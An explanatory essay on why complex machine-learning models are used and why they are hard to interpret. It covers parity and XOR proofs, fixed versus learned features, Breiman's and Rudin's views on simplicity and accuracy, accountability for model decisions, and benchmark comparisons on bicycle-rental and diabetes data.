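# Why complex machine-learning models are used, and why they resist interrogation

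## What simple and complex models are, and what it means to question one

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a case, called features, into a prediction. A feature can be a patient's age or the brightness of a single pixel in a scan. A computer fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes, and an organisation then applies it to new ones, for example when a bank scores a loan application or a hospital estimates a patient's risk. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, while others contain billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can say in ordinary language what most of those numbers do.

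People often argue that builders turn to complex models because simple transformations of the features, such as taking a logarithm or multiplying two of them together, sometimes fail to predict the outcome accurately. They also argue that it is hard to see how a complex model reached its conclusion, so those who must answer for the decision cannot explain it.

Each step of the argument can hold for one system and fail for another, so each needs checking for the system at hand. A short formula applied to raw pixels will detect pedestrians poorly, but one applied to a table of loan records may do as well as any other model. A model too long to read in full may still allow a clear answer about one applicant. The stakes also vary. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, Leslie (2019) accepts that unexplained outcomes may be tolerable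 in some uses but finds them deeply problematic where the data could carry traces of discrimination.

### From the linear model to the neural network

The simplest model in wide use is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant: score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The answer to a yes-or-no question depends on whether the score is above or below zero. An extra year of age changes the score by the same amount at 20 as at 70. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare for which that would be appropriate. For instance, Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a convicted person's risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off.

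An additive model (often called a GAM, for generalised additive model) can bend in that way because it replaces each weight with a curve. The score becomes b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and a reader can study the curves one at a time. This form still leaves out interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, the same debt might be harmless for a borrower with a steady salary but ruinous for one without. Some additive models therefore add terms for chosen pairs of features, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), and a reader can inspect each of these as a shaded grid.

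Tree ensembles are more complex models that combine many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, in which each question depends on the last answer and the final answer leads to a prediction. In the random forest, the ensemble that the statistician Leo Breiman favoured, the computer grows perhaps 50 or 100 trees on the same data, with some randomness in how it builds each one, and the trees then vote. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) gives the example of drawing several of 20 features at random at every branching and splitting on one of them. Trees can include interactions between features without anyone specifying them, because a question low in a tree applies only to cases with certain answers to the questions above it.

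A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes it through a fixed non-linear function, such as a threshold. The top layer often amounts to a linear model whose inputs are the outputs of the layers below.

### The exclusive-or problem

An example with two features is the easiest way to see why anyone would need a more complex model. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Let x₁ be 1 when the lower switch is up and 0 when it is down, and let x₂ do the same for the upper switch. The light then follows a function called exclusive-or, or XOR. According to *Chapter 8: The XOR Problem*, from an online course on neural networks, a weighted sum with a threshold can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no features. The two exceptions are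 XOR and its opposite.

The proof takes four inequalities. Suppose some weights did work, with the light on whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is at least zero. Then:

- both switches down, light off: b < 0
- only the upper switch up, light on: w₂ + b ≥ 0
- only the lower switch up, light on: w₁ + b ≥ 0
- both switches up, light off: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two "light on" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, which is the same as w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than zero. But the condition for both switches up requires it to be less than zero, so no weights can satisfy all the conditions.

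An additive model fails as well, because its curve for a yes-or-no feature has only two points, and a straight line already passes through any two points.

Now add one more feature, the product x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both switches are up. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ comes to 0 with both switches down, 1 with either one up, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both up. Every case is right. The model is again a weighted sum, with three weights, and a reader can check it in a few seconds. It only needed somebody to think of multiplying the two switches together. (Squaring their difference works too, so the useful transformation need not be unique.)

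Two features have only one product, but 100 features give 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five, not counting squares, logarithms or ratios. Breiman counts about 40,000 features when 30 variables are expanded to include their powers and products up to the fourth degree. People also can't tell from the data what degree they will need. MIT's *Feature representation* (2022), a chapter of course notes, shows a dataset with two features on which a linear classifier failed with powers and products up to the second, third and fourth degree, and succeeded at the fifth. A computer can try many candidates, but the more it tries, the more of them will match the past cases by luck and then fail on new ones.

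It is also unsafe to shorten the search by keeping only the features that look useful alone. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, knowing the lower switch's position doesn't by itself help an observer predict the light, which is on half the time whichever way that switch points. The same is true of the upper switch, so a screening step that tested the switches one by one would discard both.

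Breiman encountered this in practice in the 1970s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency funded an attempt to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. The researchers had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They ran large linear regressions, selected variables, added squares and interactions of those variables, and pruned again. The final model raised too many false alarms, and Breiman calls the project a failure. He regretted that he could not go back to it with later tools. It is hard to say whether those tools would have succeeded, since the weather records may not have held enough information about the next day's ozone.

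### Fixed and learned features

In the staircase example, a person chose the transformation before fitting the model. Features chosen this way are called fixed features, and a model is linear only relative to the features chosen. The MIT notes give an example with one feature, x, where the positive examples lie below −1 or above +1 and the negative ones lie in between. No single cut on the line separates the two groups, but if x² is added as a second feature, the rule "x² is greater than 1" separates them. That rule is linear in x² but non-linear in x. A claim that "a linear model is enough" therefore means little until one knows who chose the features and how much work went into them.

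Sometimes a model can be simple because an engineer has already solved most of the problem by hand when designing its inputs. *Linear separability and feature design*, a course handout by Fleuret, gives the example of detecting people in photographs. The grey level of a pixel is little help, because clothes, skin and background can all be dark or light. But the directions of the edges follow a distinctive pattern when a person is present, and a linear classifier does very well on statistics of those directions.

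A neural network instead learns its transformations during training. *Chapter 11: Breaking Through*, from the same online course as the exclusive-or proof, treats this as the crucial difference from methods where the practitioner picks the transformation. Two units in a middle layer are enough for the staircase example. One gives 1 when x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5, meaning at least one switch is up. The other gives 1 when x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5, meaning the switches are not both up. The output unit gives 1 when both of these do. The two "light on" cases give the output unit the same inputs, so they become a single point, and one straight line separates that point from the other cases.

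Those two units have readable names, "at least one" and "not both", because a person chose their weights for a textbook. Training only adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and does not require any unit to represent something that has a name. Teachers often describe image networks as building up from edges to textures to parts to whole objects, but how well that description fits real networks has to be tested by experiment.

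### What one can ask of a model

To interrogate a model is to ask why it reached a conclusion and what would have changed that conclusion, and to get answers that are true of the model. People want to know different things. A regulator may ask how a model scores people in general. An applicant whom a bank has turned down is more likely to ask why that application failed, or what would have made it succeed. A hospital buying a model trained elsewhere on other patients needs to know whether it will make errors on the hospital's own patients.

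Answering one of these questions about a model may not help answer the others. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with logistic regression, a linear method, and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can therefore learn what changes their scores and act on it. A borrower who keeps asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount will improve her debt ratio, and therefore her score, without becoming more likely to repay. The model makes it fairly easy to see what would change a score, but once enough borrowers use that information, the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform.

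Drawing on philosophy and cognitive science, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that people who ask "why?" want to know why one outcome occurred rather than another (such as refusal rather than approval), want only a few relevant causes, and want to be able to ask follow-up questions. A full printout of a model's arithmetic would be accurate but would meet none of these needs.

Lipton also distinguishes three senses in which a person might follow a model. Simulatability means that a person could follow the whole model, taking the inputs and weights and working through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that a person can follow its parts, because each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that a person can follow its training, for example by proving that the fitting procedure will reach a single solution,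 as is possible for linear models. A reader can follow the parts and training of a linear model with 10,000 well-labelled features, but no one could hold the whole model in mind.

This means we cannot neatly rank the models on the ladder by readability. Lipton argues that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that linear models often match networks only by relying on heavily engineered, unintuitive features. Even a clear weight can mislead, since the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features record old age, infancy or weak immunity. Researchers still use Lipton's scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three properties and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can trace them.

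Lipton treats post-hoc explanations separately. These are accounts of a model's output that another method produces after training. They may be useful without showing how the model works, but he warns that they can also be plausible but wrong.

### Opacity and accountability

Complexity is only one reason a person may be unable to question a model. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, when a company or state keeps the model from view; lack of technical training, when the material is open but the people affected cannot read it; and the scale and workings of the model itself. Disclosure addresses secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that it lets decision-makers answer questions from regulators and affected people, and lets those people contest mistakes. Courses and expert advisers can help with a lack of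 training, but neither they nor disclosure do much about the third source. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that when a system relies on machine learning, even an expert will typically not know how it identified a pattern, or what the pattern is.

A secret scorecard with ten weights is a black box to the applicant, but publishing it would let the applicant see how it works. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would do little to make it understandable, because the network is too complex. People who complain about "black boxes" often confuse this kind of opacity with secrecy, but only opacity that remains after publication supports the argument that complexity damages accountability.

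Accountability has a fairly settled definition from the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a regulator, a single patient or the general public. The forum can question and judge the actor, and an unfavourable verdict may bring consequences such as a penalty. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), which applies the definition to computer systems, quotes Bovens's requirement that the forum be able to "interrogate the actor" and question whether the information it has received is adequate.

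On this definition, the hospital is accountable, and the model is part of what it must account for. The hospital can explain why it bought the model, how it tested it, which staff may overrule it and what happened when they did, all without understanding the model's inner workings. But it may be unable to explain why the model gave a particular patient a low score, which is sometimes what the forum wants to know. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) accordingly treats explainability as one tool for accountability and not a complete solution. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, also treats accountability as broader than interpretability. It holds that accountability exists only when an actor, a forum, standards, consequences and a process for explanation are all present.

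Others treat the AI system itself as the actor. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) complains that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss its actions with it, let alone sanction it. This standard is more demanding and makes the model's opacity matter more. The narrower reading, which treats organisations as the actors, is more useful for most disputes about loans or diagnoses because organisations can pay damages and change their practices. But Leslie notes that it may be difficult to establish who should answer for an AI system, because so many people take part in designing, producing and running it. That difficulty would arise with a very simple model too.

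*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* cites an objection from Zerilli and colleagues, who suspect that people hold machines to a higher standard than each other, since human explanations sometimes fall short of what critics ask of software. Lipton similarly argues that humans are not transparent in any of his three senses, and that the reasons they give may come from a different process than the one that produced the decision. The objection has some force against a demand for complete transparency, but less against Bovens's definition, under which human decision-makers must also give reasons and face questions about them. Some laws add specific duties to explain.

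### Breiman's claim of 2001

The idea that making models more accurate makes them harder to understand is older than today's neural networks, and its best-known statement is Breiman's. He thought most of his fellow statisticians began by assuming a simple formula for how nature had produced the data, and rarely checked how well it predicted. He wanted them to judge models by their accuracy on data not used to fit them. By that test, he wrote, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict."

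To make his case, he gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since working out how 100 trees had arrived at their vote was "a Herculean task". He compared the forest with a single tree, grown by his own earlier method, on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on all ten. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising letters of the alphabet, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. He described the same trade-off for linear regression, which gives a fairly readable picture but is usually less accurate than a neural network.

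Breiman called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better. He advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model worked, and he added that a statistician with a definite goal faced no dilemma. Rudin replies that the conflict between simplicity and accuracy is not general, and that Breiman saw one because he counted only linear models and unoptimised trees as simple.

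## Mathematical results on when simple transformations fail and when they suffice

Breiman and Rudin disagree about whether accurate models have to be complex, and each can cite theorems in support. Some theorems describe prediction problems on which any list of transformations chosen in advance fails. Others give conditions under which a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, or better.

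### Parity

The staircase light described earlier was on when exactly one of its two switches was up. Parity extends that rule to any number of switches. The light is on when an odd number of them are up, so flipping any one switch changes it. Predicting the light becomes hard when a panel has many switches and only some are wired to it. Suppose 41 of 656 switches are wired to the light, and the person who must predict it has records of past positions but no wiring diagram.

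Anyone with the diagram could write each of the 41 switch positions as +1 or −1 and use their product as a single feature, since the product changes sign with every flip. But a builder who relies on fixed features has to choose them before seeing any records, and those features must work for whichever of the more than 10⁴⁹ possible sets of 41 switches turns out to matter.

A feature made for one set of switches doesn't help with a different set, even a similar one. If we multiply the parities of two different sets, any switch in both sets appears twice and cancels, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. The product is the parity of the switches that belong to only one of the two sets. When all positions are equally likely, that parity is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is zero. The parities of the two sets are therefore uncorrelated, even if the sets have 40 of their 41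 switches in common.

Each feature can therefore help with only a few parities. If a feature always lies between −1 and +1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. For example, it can match one parity perfectly and have no correlation with the rest, or it can have a correlation of 0.1 with at most 100 of them. For N features, the squared correlations add up to at most N across more than 10⁴⁹ parities.

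Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, turned this into a lower bound on a linear model's error. They measured error by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s), where y is the true label (+1 or −1) and s is the model's score. The loss is zero when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and a model that always gives a score of zero has a loss of 1. Take any list of N features with values between −1 and +1, and let B be the largest norm allowed for the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Let k be the number of bits that count, and suppose that k is odd, at least 3 and no more than a sixteenth of all the bits. Then there is some parity for which every such linear model has

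loss ≥ 1/2 − (√N · B) / (2ᵏ · √2)

The bound starts from 1/2 rather than 1 because half of the examples in the data are much easier than the rest, and the proof allows the linear model zero loss on those.

For k = 41 and B = 1,000, a loss of 1/4 requires √N to be at least 2⁴¹ · √2 / 4,000, or about 780 million, so the list would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ features. For k = 21, it would need about 550,000, which an ordinary computer can handle. Each extra bit that counts quadruples the required number of features. Larger weights can make up for a shorter list, but for k = 41 and a million features, their norm would have to be at least 780 million.

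### How a network finds the relevant bits

Daniely and Malach also proved that a two-layer neural network can learn these parities by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The proof depends on the easy half of the data. In the random half, every bit is set by a coin toss. In the easy half, the k bits that count all agree, and because k is odd, the label equals their shared value. Each bit that counts therefore matches the label in three-quarters of all examples, while the remaining bits each match it in only half.

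The first step of gradient descent picks up that difference. In some hidden units, the weights on the relevant bits grow by similar amounts and the other weights stay small, so these units respond to how many of the relevant bits are +1. The output layer then has to combine units with different thresholds into a zigzag that changes sign each time the count goes up by one. The network could build a feature from the right bits only after seeing the data.

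The guarantee requires that the data give some indication of which bits matter, and that k be at most about the tenth root of the total number of bits. Ignoring a constant that the theorem does not specify, 41 relevant bits would require inputs of about 10¹⁶ bits, so the guarantee does not cover the panel of 656 switches. The analysis also assumes that each gradient is computed over the whole distribution of examples, whereas real training has only a sample. When inputs are long enough for both theorems to hold, the number of units the network needs grows only as a power of k, while the fixed list grows exponentially.

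A small experiment suggests that the gap also appears at less extreme sizes. Daniely and Malach trained models to determine whether the sum of the handwritten digits in an image was odd or even. With one digit, a network with 512 hidden units did only slightly better than several kinds of linear model on fixed features. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the linear models did barely better than chance.

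Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) showed in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that the hint in the data matters. They studied data modelled on images, in which each input is a mixture of patterns, such as lines or rectangles, and the label depends on how many patterns of a relevant kind are present. They proved a similar bound against fixed features and showed that a network trained by gradient descent succeeds. When they removed the structure by making every pattern appear independently half the time, no efficient statistical-query algorithm could do even slightly better than chance. Such an algorithm uses only approximate averages over the data, not single examples. Shi and colleagues count the usual forms of gradient descent among these algorithms, although that is a simplification. On their account, networks outperform fixed features by exploiting regularities in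 the inputs, and lose that advantage when the regularities are absent.

Random features can also fail on some targets that are much smoother than parity. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) studied how well a weighted sum of random features, which are functions chosen at random before training, can approximate a single ReLU unit. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. When the inputs follow a bell curve in d dimensions, for some ReLU units even a mean squared error of 1/50 requires exponentially many features in d, exponentially large weights, or both. Gradient-based methods, however, learn a single unit easily. Yehudai and Shamir used this result to criticize a group of proofs that very wide networks train successfully. In those proofs the hidden weights hardly change, so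 the network behaves like a linear model on random features, and the proofs cannot explain successes that random features could not match.

Methods with fixed features can also require many training examples. In *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) describe how, for bell-curve inputs with d features, random-feature methods need on the order of d² examples to learn the second-degree part of a target and d³ to learn the third-degree part. With 1,000 features, that is roughly a million examples for the second-degree part and a billion for the third. They found that on targets built up in layers, two-layer networks needed fewer examples than random-feature methods, and three-layer networks needed fewer still.

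### Learning under every distribution of inputs

All of these results assume a particular distribution of inputs, and a sceptic could object that researchers chose distributions that suit networks. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) turned this objection into an open question in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory. They asked whether a linear model can also learn a class of functions if gradient descent on a reasonably natural network learns that class under every input distribution.

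Parity could not settle the question. Linear models on fixed features cannot represent all parities efficiently, but a network that must learn them under every input distribution must also learn them from uniformly random bits, where the hint disappears. Researchers have designed networks that learn parities anyway by imitating Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, but these designs are not natural.

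There was also reason to expect the answer to be yes. In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) had proved that if gradient descent can learn a class of functions under every data distribution, a modest number of random features is enough to approximate most functions in the class. For a given gradient precision, that number is at most a fixed power of the number of training steps times the number of weights. They interpret this as a limit on what gradient descent can do without assumptions about the data distribution.

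Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, showed that the answer is no. Each function in his proof can be pictured as a clerk's rule for flagging a form with m pages and m² yes-or-no questions on each page, so m = 3 gives 27 questions. Each page has its own checklist of required answers, which may cover many or few of its questions. The clerk flags the form if the answers on at least one page satisfy that page's whole checklist. Each choice of checklists gives one function, and the learner must work out the checklists from forms the clerk has already flagged or passed.

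Dimension complexity measures how hard a class of functions is for fixed features. It is the smallest number of fixed features with which a linear model can match the sign of every function in the class on every possible input. Unlike Daniely and Malach's bound, it does not limit the size of the weights. For the checklist functions, it is at least 2^(cm) for some positive constant c.

That lower bound comes from work by Razborov and Sherstov in 2010. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) gives a short derivation. It uses a huge table with a row for each way of filling in the form, a column for each choice of checklists, and +1 or −1 in each cell. If p fixed features were enough, the linear models' scores would fill a second table with the same signs and rank at most p, meaning that all its columns would be combinations of at most p of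 them. Razborov and Sherstov had proved that no table of low rank has the required signs. Patel used the same functions to answer a companion question from Feldman and colleagues about statistical-query algorithms. But Patel's learning algorithm is purpose-built, which left open whether an ordinary-looking network could do the same job.

Barzilai's network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each unit takes as input the answers on a single page. Training has two stages. The first takes one gradient step on the hidden layer, using only the signs of the gradients and adding random noise to the units' thresholds while computing the step. The second keeps the hidden layer fixed and fits the output weights one example at a time.

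The first stage produces counters. Call an answer a violation if the page's checklist requires the opposite. A page satisfies its checklist exactly when it contains no violations, so a unit that counted violations would be a very useful feature. Because of the noise, a few hidden units happen to be active only on a handful of forms that satisfy the checklist for their page, and so contain no violations there. The gradient step adds 1 to the weight of every answer that appears in those forms and leaves the other weights unchanged. On a new form, the input to such a unit drops by 1 for each answer that appeared in none of those forms, and the violations are among those answers. The layer has to be very wide because few units meet this condition. The output layer then combines counters with different thresholds to approximate each checklist.

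The whole procedure reaches any chosen error rate below 1/4, under every distribution of inputs. Its running time is at most e raised to the power of m^(2/3) times a constant and the square of a logarithm. The fixed features need a number of dimensions exponential in m. If we ignore the constants and logarithms, m = 1,000 gives an exponent of about 100 for the network and 1,000 for the fixed features. Neither computation is practical at that size, and the form would have a billion questions, but the theorem is about growth. If the network has a computing budget of R steps, the fixed features need at least R^(c·(log R)^(1/3)) dimensions, where c is another constant. That exponent rises with R, so no fixed power such as R² or R¹⁰ is enough as R grows. Mathematicians call such growth superpolynomial.

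How natural the training method is remains debatable. Barzilai points out that theorists often analyse two-stage training and added noise, but he leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without the noise, would achieve a similar separation. *VALG* (2026), which tested an AI research agent on open problems from the same conference, poses this question for a fully connected network trained in the ordinary way, but the agent made only partial progress on it. In Barzilai's network, each unit is connected to only one page, so the division of questions into pages is built in before training.

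His result is also compatible with Karchmer and Malach's. They allow approximation and exclude a small share of the functions, while dimension complexity requires an exact fit for every function on every input. They also proved that the gap between the two standards can be unlimited. Fixed features may therefore work well enough for all but a few choices of checklists.

These theorems rule out linear models on features chosen in advance, but not models that a person could read. The rule "the light is on when an odd number of these 41 switches are up" fits in one sentence, and a set of checklists is about as readable as a rule can be. In both cases, the difficulty is finding the rule among an enormous number of candidates. Gradient descent produces an accurate predictor without writing the rule down, and that predictor is a wide layer of numbers. A complex model can therefore be the practical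 way to predict something that has a simple description.

### Noise and the number of good models

The case for simple models starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often predict the same dataset about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, and these models together are now called the Rashomon set. Breiman used the effect to criticize statisticians who infer causes from a fitted formula, because two of them could fit different formulas to the same data, find that both passed the usual tests, and reach different conclusions about nature. Rudin uses the same effect to dispute Breiman's claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict, arguing that if there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

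Semenova, Rudin and Parr published the argument in 2022, and Rudin restates it. It is geometrical: each model is a point in a space, with similar models close together. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of models around a complicated one, such as a polynomial of high degree, the ball will include smoother functions than the one at its centre. If the ball is big enough, it will include a polynomial of lower degree. Every model in the ball predicts about equally well, so this simpler polynomial will predict about as well as the complicated one.

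Rudin argues that the set of about equally good models should be large because of noise, the variation in the outcome that the recorded features cannot predict. Noise makes the loss vary more from one sample to the next, so a model fitted to past cases does worse on new ones. The analyst sees the poor test results and restricts the search to simpler models. Within that smaller space, a larger share of the models look about equally good.

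The argument assumes that there is enough noise to make the Rashomon set large, and that the simpler kind of model can closely approximate the more complex kind. Parity shows why the second assumption is needed, because noise alone does not make simpler models more accurate. Suppose a machine sets a panel's switches by coin toss and a fault reverses the light 30% of the time. Even someone with the wiring diagram would be wrong in 30% of cases, but any model that leaves out even one of the 41 relevant switches would still be wrong half the time.

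Rudin uses the argument to divide machine-learning problems into noisy and noiseless ones. In a noisy problem, such as predicting reoffending or illness, two cases with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. In a noiseless problem, the features determine the outcome, as the pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a chair. She counts most problems with tabular data as noisy, including Breiman's own examples, such as the failed ozone forecasts, and holds that small models do about as well as anything else on tabular problems of this kind. She counts computer vision and language, where very complex networks dominate, as noiseless.

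Her experience fits the theory. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could see what the simpler model was doing, and their comments helped her team fix the dataset, which made the predictions more accurate. She adds that most noisy problems need slightly more than a linear model, such as an additive model with few terms or a small decision tree.

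Rudin's complaint that Breiman's trees were unoptimised refers to CART, Breiman's program, which chose splits and pruned branches by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best small tree overall. Such a search was hardly possible on the computers of 1984. Newer programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. A weak result from CART therefore did not prove that no good small tree existed.

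The division is useful, though some tasks fall on both sides of it. Noise limits how accurately any model can predict from a chest scan whether a patient will be alive in five years, because patients with nearly identical scans have different outcomes. But a short formula on raw pixels will probably miss what the scan does reveal, so someone still has to turn the pixels into useful features before a small model can compete with a larger one.

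Poor measurement gives a more exact reason for simple models to do well. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which the outcome depends on some true state, such as a patient's health, but the model sees only an imperfect measurement of it. If the state and the measurement follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, any relationship between state and outcome can be split into a straight-line part, a second-degree part, a third-degree part and so on. Predicting from the measurement multiplies the straight-line part by r, the second-degree part by r² and the third-degree part by r³, so the most complicated patterns fade fastest. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the straight-line part survives but only an eighth of the third-degree part. If the relationship has no straight-line part, however, poor measurement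 will not create one, and a linear model will not detect the relationship.

### When the data change between training and use

The results so far assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. But organisations often train a model in one hospital and use it in another, or train it on last year's borrowers and apply it to this year's. Lin and colleagues prove that a linear model can be more accurate than a flexible one in such situations, even if the flexible model has learned its training data perfectly.

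Their Proposition 1 splits the best possible prediction in each place into two parts. One part, ℓ, is linear and is the same in both places. The other is whatever a linear model cannot capture: g_s in the source, where training happens, and g_t in the target, where people use the model. The flexible model predicts ℓ + g_s, since it has learned everything the source has to teach, while the linear model predicts ℓ alone. In the target, the linear model misses g_t and the flexible model is off by g_t − g_s. Random variation in the outcome adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels in the comparison:

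squared error of flexible model − squared error of linear model = ‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩

Here ‖g_s‖² is the average square of the nonlinear part learned in the source. The second term contains the overlap between this part and the true nonlinear part in the target, which is the average product of the two. If ‖g_s‖² is 4 and the overlap is 1, the flexible model's squared error is higher by 4 − 2 × 1 = 2.

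Those numbers arise, for example, if the same curve has a typical height of 2 in the first hospital and 0.5 in the second. The linear model leaves out the curve, which gives it a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25 from the curve. The flexible model predicts a height of 2, which is 1.5 too high, so its squared error is 2.25. If the curve had kept its full height, the overlap would have been 4 and the difference 4 − 8 = −4, in favor of the flexible model. The two models have equal error when the overlap is half the squared size of the learned part. Learning a nonlinear pattern can therefore increase error in the second hospital even if the pattern is real in both, when it is much weaker in the second.

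With limited data, the flexible model usually has a larger estimation error because it has more to estimate. If its average error exceeds the linear model's by 2 in the same example, the break-even overlap rises from 2 to 3. This extension relies on what Lin and colleagues call strong assumptions about how the estimation errors align with the true patterns.

The proposition also assumes that the features have the same distribution in both places, that the prediction is a number judged by squared error, and that only the nonlinear part changes. The linear model's advantage depends mostly on the last assumption. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a change could occur when the features stand in for something unrecorded and their connection to it varies with the hospital, the measuring device or the policy. But the linear part could change for the same reason. If a straight-line relationship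 weakens or reverses in the new hospital, the linear model will make errors there too. A flexible model trained on data from several hospitals might learn to use only the patterns that hold across hospitals.

The result can also favour a linear model on logarithms or squares over one with learned features, which is a reason to prefer the simpler model even when nobody needs it explained. It also shows why the common practice of testing a model on a random share of the records, set aside beforehand, can mislead. Those records come from the same hospital and years as the rest, so a pattern peculiar to that hospital will pass the test.

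### Telling which kind of task one has

Each of these theorems assumes something that an analyst with a real dataset doesn't know. Applying Proposition 1 requires knowing the overlap between the old pattern and the new one, which nobody can calculate until the new hospital's outcomes are available. Applying Rudin's argument requires knowing the amount of noise, and the usual sign of noise is that every model tried so far predicts badly.

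That sign is unreliable. Suppose two panels each have 656 switches, all set by coin toss. On the first, whether the light is on depends on whether an odd or even number of 41 particular switches are on. On the second, the light is also set by coin toss. Any model that uses 40 switches or fewer will be right half the time on either panel, so an analyst who tried only such models couldn't tell the panels apart. Yet the first light can be predicted perfectly, while no model can predict the second better than chance. Gaussian elimination can recover the first panel's rule from slightly more than 656 records, if someone thinks to try it.

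Few real tasks are likely to be as extreme as either panel. Loan records and scans contain some noise, some patterns that a short formula can capture and perhaps some that it can't. Analysts can't get the proportions from a theorem, so they have to estimate them by fitting simple and complex models to the same records and comparing their errors on cases left out of the fitting.

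## Comparisons of simple and complex models on the same data

Researchers who compare models on data not used to fit them usually repeat the test to reduce the effect of chance. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, they divide the dataset into five parts, train each model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been used for testing.

### Bicycle rentals and diabetes

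The answer can differ completely between two ordinary tables of data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, ran ten models on six datasets. One dataset records bicycle rentals over 17,379 hours, with 13 features such as the hour, the temperature and whether it was a working day. Another holds health survey data on 70,692 people, with 21 features, and the task is to tell who has diabetes. Six of the ten models scored as follows:

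| Model | Bicycle rentals: error (lower is better) | Diabetes: AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| Additive, one curve per feature | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Additive, with pairs of features | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| Single decision tree | 58.6 | 0.656 |
| Neural network | 56.1 | 0.824 |
| XGBoost (a tree ensemble) | 40.6 | 0.823 |

The bicycle error is the square root of the average squared miss. It is measured in bicycles, and large misses count for more than small ones. Both additive models come from one program, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds its curves out of many small decision trees.

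The plain additive model predicts bicycle rentals poorly because the effect of the hour depends on the type of day. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows that rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes on working days, but rise to a single broad peak around midday on days off. A plain additive model has only one curve for the hour, which must be a compromise between these patterns. It can add or subtract a fixed amount for working days, but this moves the curve up or down without changing its shape. The model will therefore tend to predict too few riders at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday and too many at 8 a.m. on a Sunday. Adding a term for the hour and the working day together removes the problem.

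XGBoost's error is 101 bicycles lower than the linear model's. Using curves instead of straight lines accounts for 42 of those, and adding interactions between pairs of features accounts for another 50. Everything else XGBoost can do, such as combining three or more features, accounts for only 9. The single decision tree also does much better than the plain additive model, because a split low in the tree can use the hour for working days alone.

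The diabetes scores use a different measure, the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with diabetes than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Apart from the single tree, all of Koike's models score between 0.823 and 0.832, so the best ranks about nine more pairs per thousand correctly than the worst. A weighted sum does as well as XGBoost. The survey data seem to contain limited information about who has diabetes, and the linear model captures nearly as much of it as any other model.

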